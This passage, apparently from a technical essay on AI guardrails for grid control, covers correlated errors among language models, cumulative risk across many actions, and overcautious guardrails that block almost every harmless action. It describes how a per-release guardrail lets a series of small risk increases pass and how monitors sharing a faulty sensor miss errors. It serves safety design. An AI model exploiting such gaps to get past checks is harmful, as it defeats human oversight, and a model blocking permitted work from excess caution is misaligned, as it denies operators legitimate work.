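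### Evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have measured how often a Predictor and a proof miss the same hazard. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons between ordinary language models. These comparisons matter for a combined system because a team might use one model to draft the verifier's assumptions and another to review them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

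Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure also doesn't carry over directly to checks that only approve or block, since two such checks always agree when both are wrong. For these checks, it is more useful to measure how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, which is the share of cases with at least one of two models wrong in which both give the same wrong answer. For the two grid checks, this share would be about 0.5 per cent if misses were independent and about 6 per cent if β were a tenth.

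If more accurate checks share more of their errors, improving both checks could make the pair worse. Suppose each check improves from missing 1 per cent of harmful actions to missing 0.5 per cent, but β, the share of misses with a common cause, rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The proportion of harmful actions that get past both checks then rises from 0.11 to 0.20 per cent. Kim and colleagues did not measure β, so this example shows only what could happen.

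More recent results also show models making the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

For a list of hazards, the share of questions that all 15 models got wrong is more relevant than the majority vote. If only one model mentions that the batteries might respond late, engineers can measure the delay. Asking several models is therefore still worthwhile, although it helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. Even if every model had been wrong half the time, independent errors would have left all 15 wrong on only about 0.003 per cent of questions, compared with the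 actual 1.6 per cent. An open-ended list is also harder than a multiple-choice test, where a model can be right by luck.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the study closest to a Predictor's work. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. For comparison, Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference to the result. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster with some noise.

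That conclusion is too strong, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose each event really has a 30 per cent chance, and two forecasters miss that figure by independent amounts, typically 15 percentage points. By this definition, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.9, because both forecasts are far too low whenever the event happens. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. But these are old models, and the study can't show whether newer ones share the bias.

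Together these studies are good evidence against treating language models from different companies as independent checks, but weaker evidence against treating a Predictor and a verifier that way. A verifier doesn't share a language model's mistakes in reasoning, but it inherits the assumptions that people or language models give it. A Predictor would learn from much the same human records as other models, and nobody has tested whether LawZero's way of labelling those records makes its errors different.

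### Small risks over many actions

Even if a pair of checks lets very little risk through on each action, the total risk can be too high if the AI acts often. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 10,000 actions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In a 2024 experiment with exploding slot machines, Bengio and colleagues found that the agent often died even under a guardrail with access to the true pattern, when that guardrail permitted actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of an explosion. They point out that 25 actions at 10 per cent each would kill the agent 93 per cent of the time.

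Dependence between actions can change the chance of any harm even when the expected number of harms stays the same. If the risk comes from one fixed fact, such as whether the old relays are still in place, the actions may be all safe or all harmful. A 1 in 10,000 chance that all 10,000 actions are harmful still gives an expected one harm, but the chance of any harm is only 1 in 10,000. If harm does occur, it occurs 10,000 times unless someone stops the system. Errors in the set of models are often like this, while risks from gusts of wind are closer to independent. An operator therefore needs to know which kind of risk a number describes before multiplying it by the number of actions.

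LawZero's guardrail checks each release separately, so it has the same problem. The heating message in the earlier example raised the chance of a death from 10 to 20 per cent, which multiplied the odds by 2.25, and it passed. If every further message that week also multiplied the odds by 2.25, each one would pass, and four messages in total would raise the chance from 10 to 74 per cent. Giving the Predictor a history of earlier messages, which the design allows, would make its estimates more accurate, but the fourth message would still pass because the rule depends only on how much that message adds.

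This is why designers have to check or assume separately that the whole deployment stays within its own limit on risk. Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing that limit among releases as a budget, if designers can establish how the risks of single releases combine. In the simplest case, the changes in log-odds add up. If the limit is a total increase of 1 in log-odds and the operator expects 10,000 releases, each may add 0.0001. At a starting probability of 10 per cent, that is a rise of 9 in a million. A Predictor that stores probabilities in 16 bits, and so in steps of about 15 in a million, could not represent such a small rise.

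They also suggest keeping a running total, which is probably more practical. Most releases add almost no risk and would use little of the budget, leaving more for the few that matter. But a running total is only as good as the estimates in it, and if the Predictor's estimates of how households react are consistently wrong, the errors will add up instead of averaging out.

### How caution adds up

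Errors on the safe side accumulate too. Suppose the forecasters, the modellers, the control engineers and the operator each in turn add a 20 per cent margin to the sudden loss of power that the batteries must cover. The assumed loss grows from 1.8 to 3.7 GW. The operator's batteries can supply only 2 GW, so no controller passes.

The cautious rule in the 2024 paper can have a similar effect, because it acts on the most alarming theory that it keeps. Suppose each theory wrongly rates 1 per cent of harmless actions as too dangerous, independently of the others. With 10 theories the rule blocks about 10 per cent of harmless actions, with 100 it blocks 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it blocks nearly all of them. Real theories overlap, so the increase would be slower. But in the slot-machine experiment, the guardrail that kept the most theories rejected almost every action, even with a more lenient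 threshold. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

Checks in parallel also produce more false alarms, since either can block an action. If each independently blocks 10 per cent of harmless actions, the pair blocks 19 per cent, and a task of ten harmless steps has a 12 per cent chance of finishing without interruption. If both checks raised their false alarms on the same actions, the pair would block 10 per cent. Independence therefore helps two checks catch more hazards but also makes them block more harmless actions.

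A strict enough risk limit can block every action. To keep the total risk over 10,000 actions below 1 per cent, an operator might allow each action a risk of one in a million. Bengio and colleagues recommend leaving a margin for the Predictor's own error. If that error could be as large as one in a thousand, the guardrail would have to block even an action with an estimated risk of zero. The operator would have to improve the Predictor, accept more risk or make the AI act less often, since widening the set of models would not help.

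### What offsets the errors, and how to measure it

The Predictor can reduce the largest term in the series by finding causes that the engineers left out. If adding the old relays to the set lowers the probability outside it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the bound on harm also falls about fivefold. The Predictor helps in this way only if it finds causes that the engineers would have missed, so a team should have the Predictor and the engineers each list causes without seeing the other's list.

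Suppose the engineers list 40 causes and the Predictor lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The Predictor has found half of the engineers' causes. If it has also found half of all causes, there are 60 in total, and since the two lists together contain 50, about 10 are on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If the engineers and the Predictor tend to overlook the same human responses, more than 10 causes are missing and the overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are. Comparing the lists with the causes of later incidents is slower but avoids this assumption.

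It is harder to measure how often the real grid falls outside the set. Engineers would need a record of about 3,000 independent failures, with the grid inside the set every time, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it falls outside in fewer than 1 in 1,000 failures. No operator is likely to have such a record for large power stations, so the estimated rate will remain largely a judgement.

Proofs remove errors of reasoning, such as a mistake in the algebra or a combination of stored energy and lost power that the designer forgot. A team can measure the benefit by planting such errors in a hundred controller designs and comparing how many the checker and experienced reviewers catch. The checker should reject every false proof unless it has a bug. Planting false assumptions would be more informative, because the checker doesn't test assumptions. If auditors find 80 of 100 planted false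 assumptions, they probably miss at least a fifth of the real ones, and perhaps many more, since somebody has already thought of the planted ones. This test could also show whether the auditing tools that Ammann wants work.

Once the system is in use, a monitor can offset an incomplete model by switching to the backup early enough to prevent harm. Engineers can measure how often it does so by replaying past failures and adding faults, such as a three-second delay in the batteries. They should record whether the alarm sounds and how much time remains when it does, and count false alarms on ordinary days.

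A monitor may also share a cause of failure with the system it watches. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor method for filtering false spikes out of the data on the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight-control computers had independently designed backups, but this filter had none. A grid monitor that reads the same faulty sensor as the controller would likewise fail to detect the error.

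To find out whether the errors of the Predictor and the verifier cancel, a team could give both the same harmful proposals and count how many get past each and how many get past both. A small general test would show little, because with 1,000 harmful proposals and β at a tenth, there is about a one in three chance that none gets past both. A test that concentrated on hazards that work through people's reactions would need fewer proposals. If each check independently misses 18 per cent of these, about 16 out of 500 would get past both, which is enough to notice.

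The team would need people or real outcomes to decide which proposals were harmful. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. If an AI judge overlooked the same human reactions as the two checks, it would accept harmful proposals that both checks had wrongly approved, and the errors would seem to cancel when they had not.
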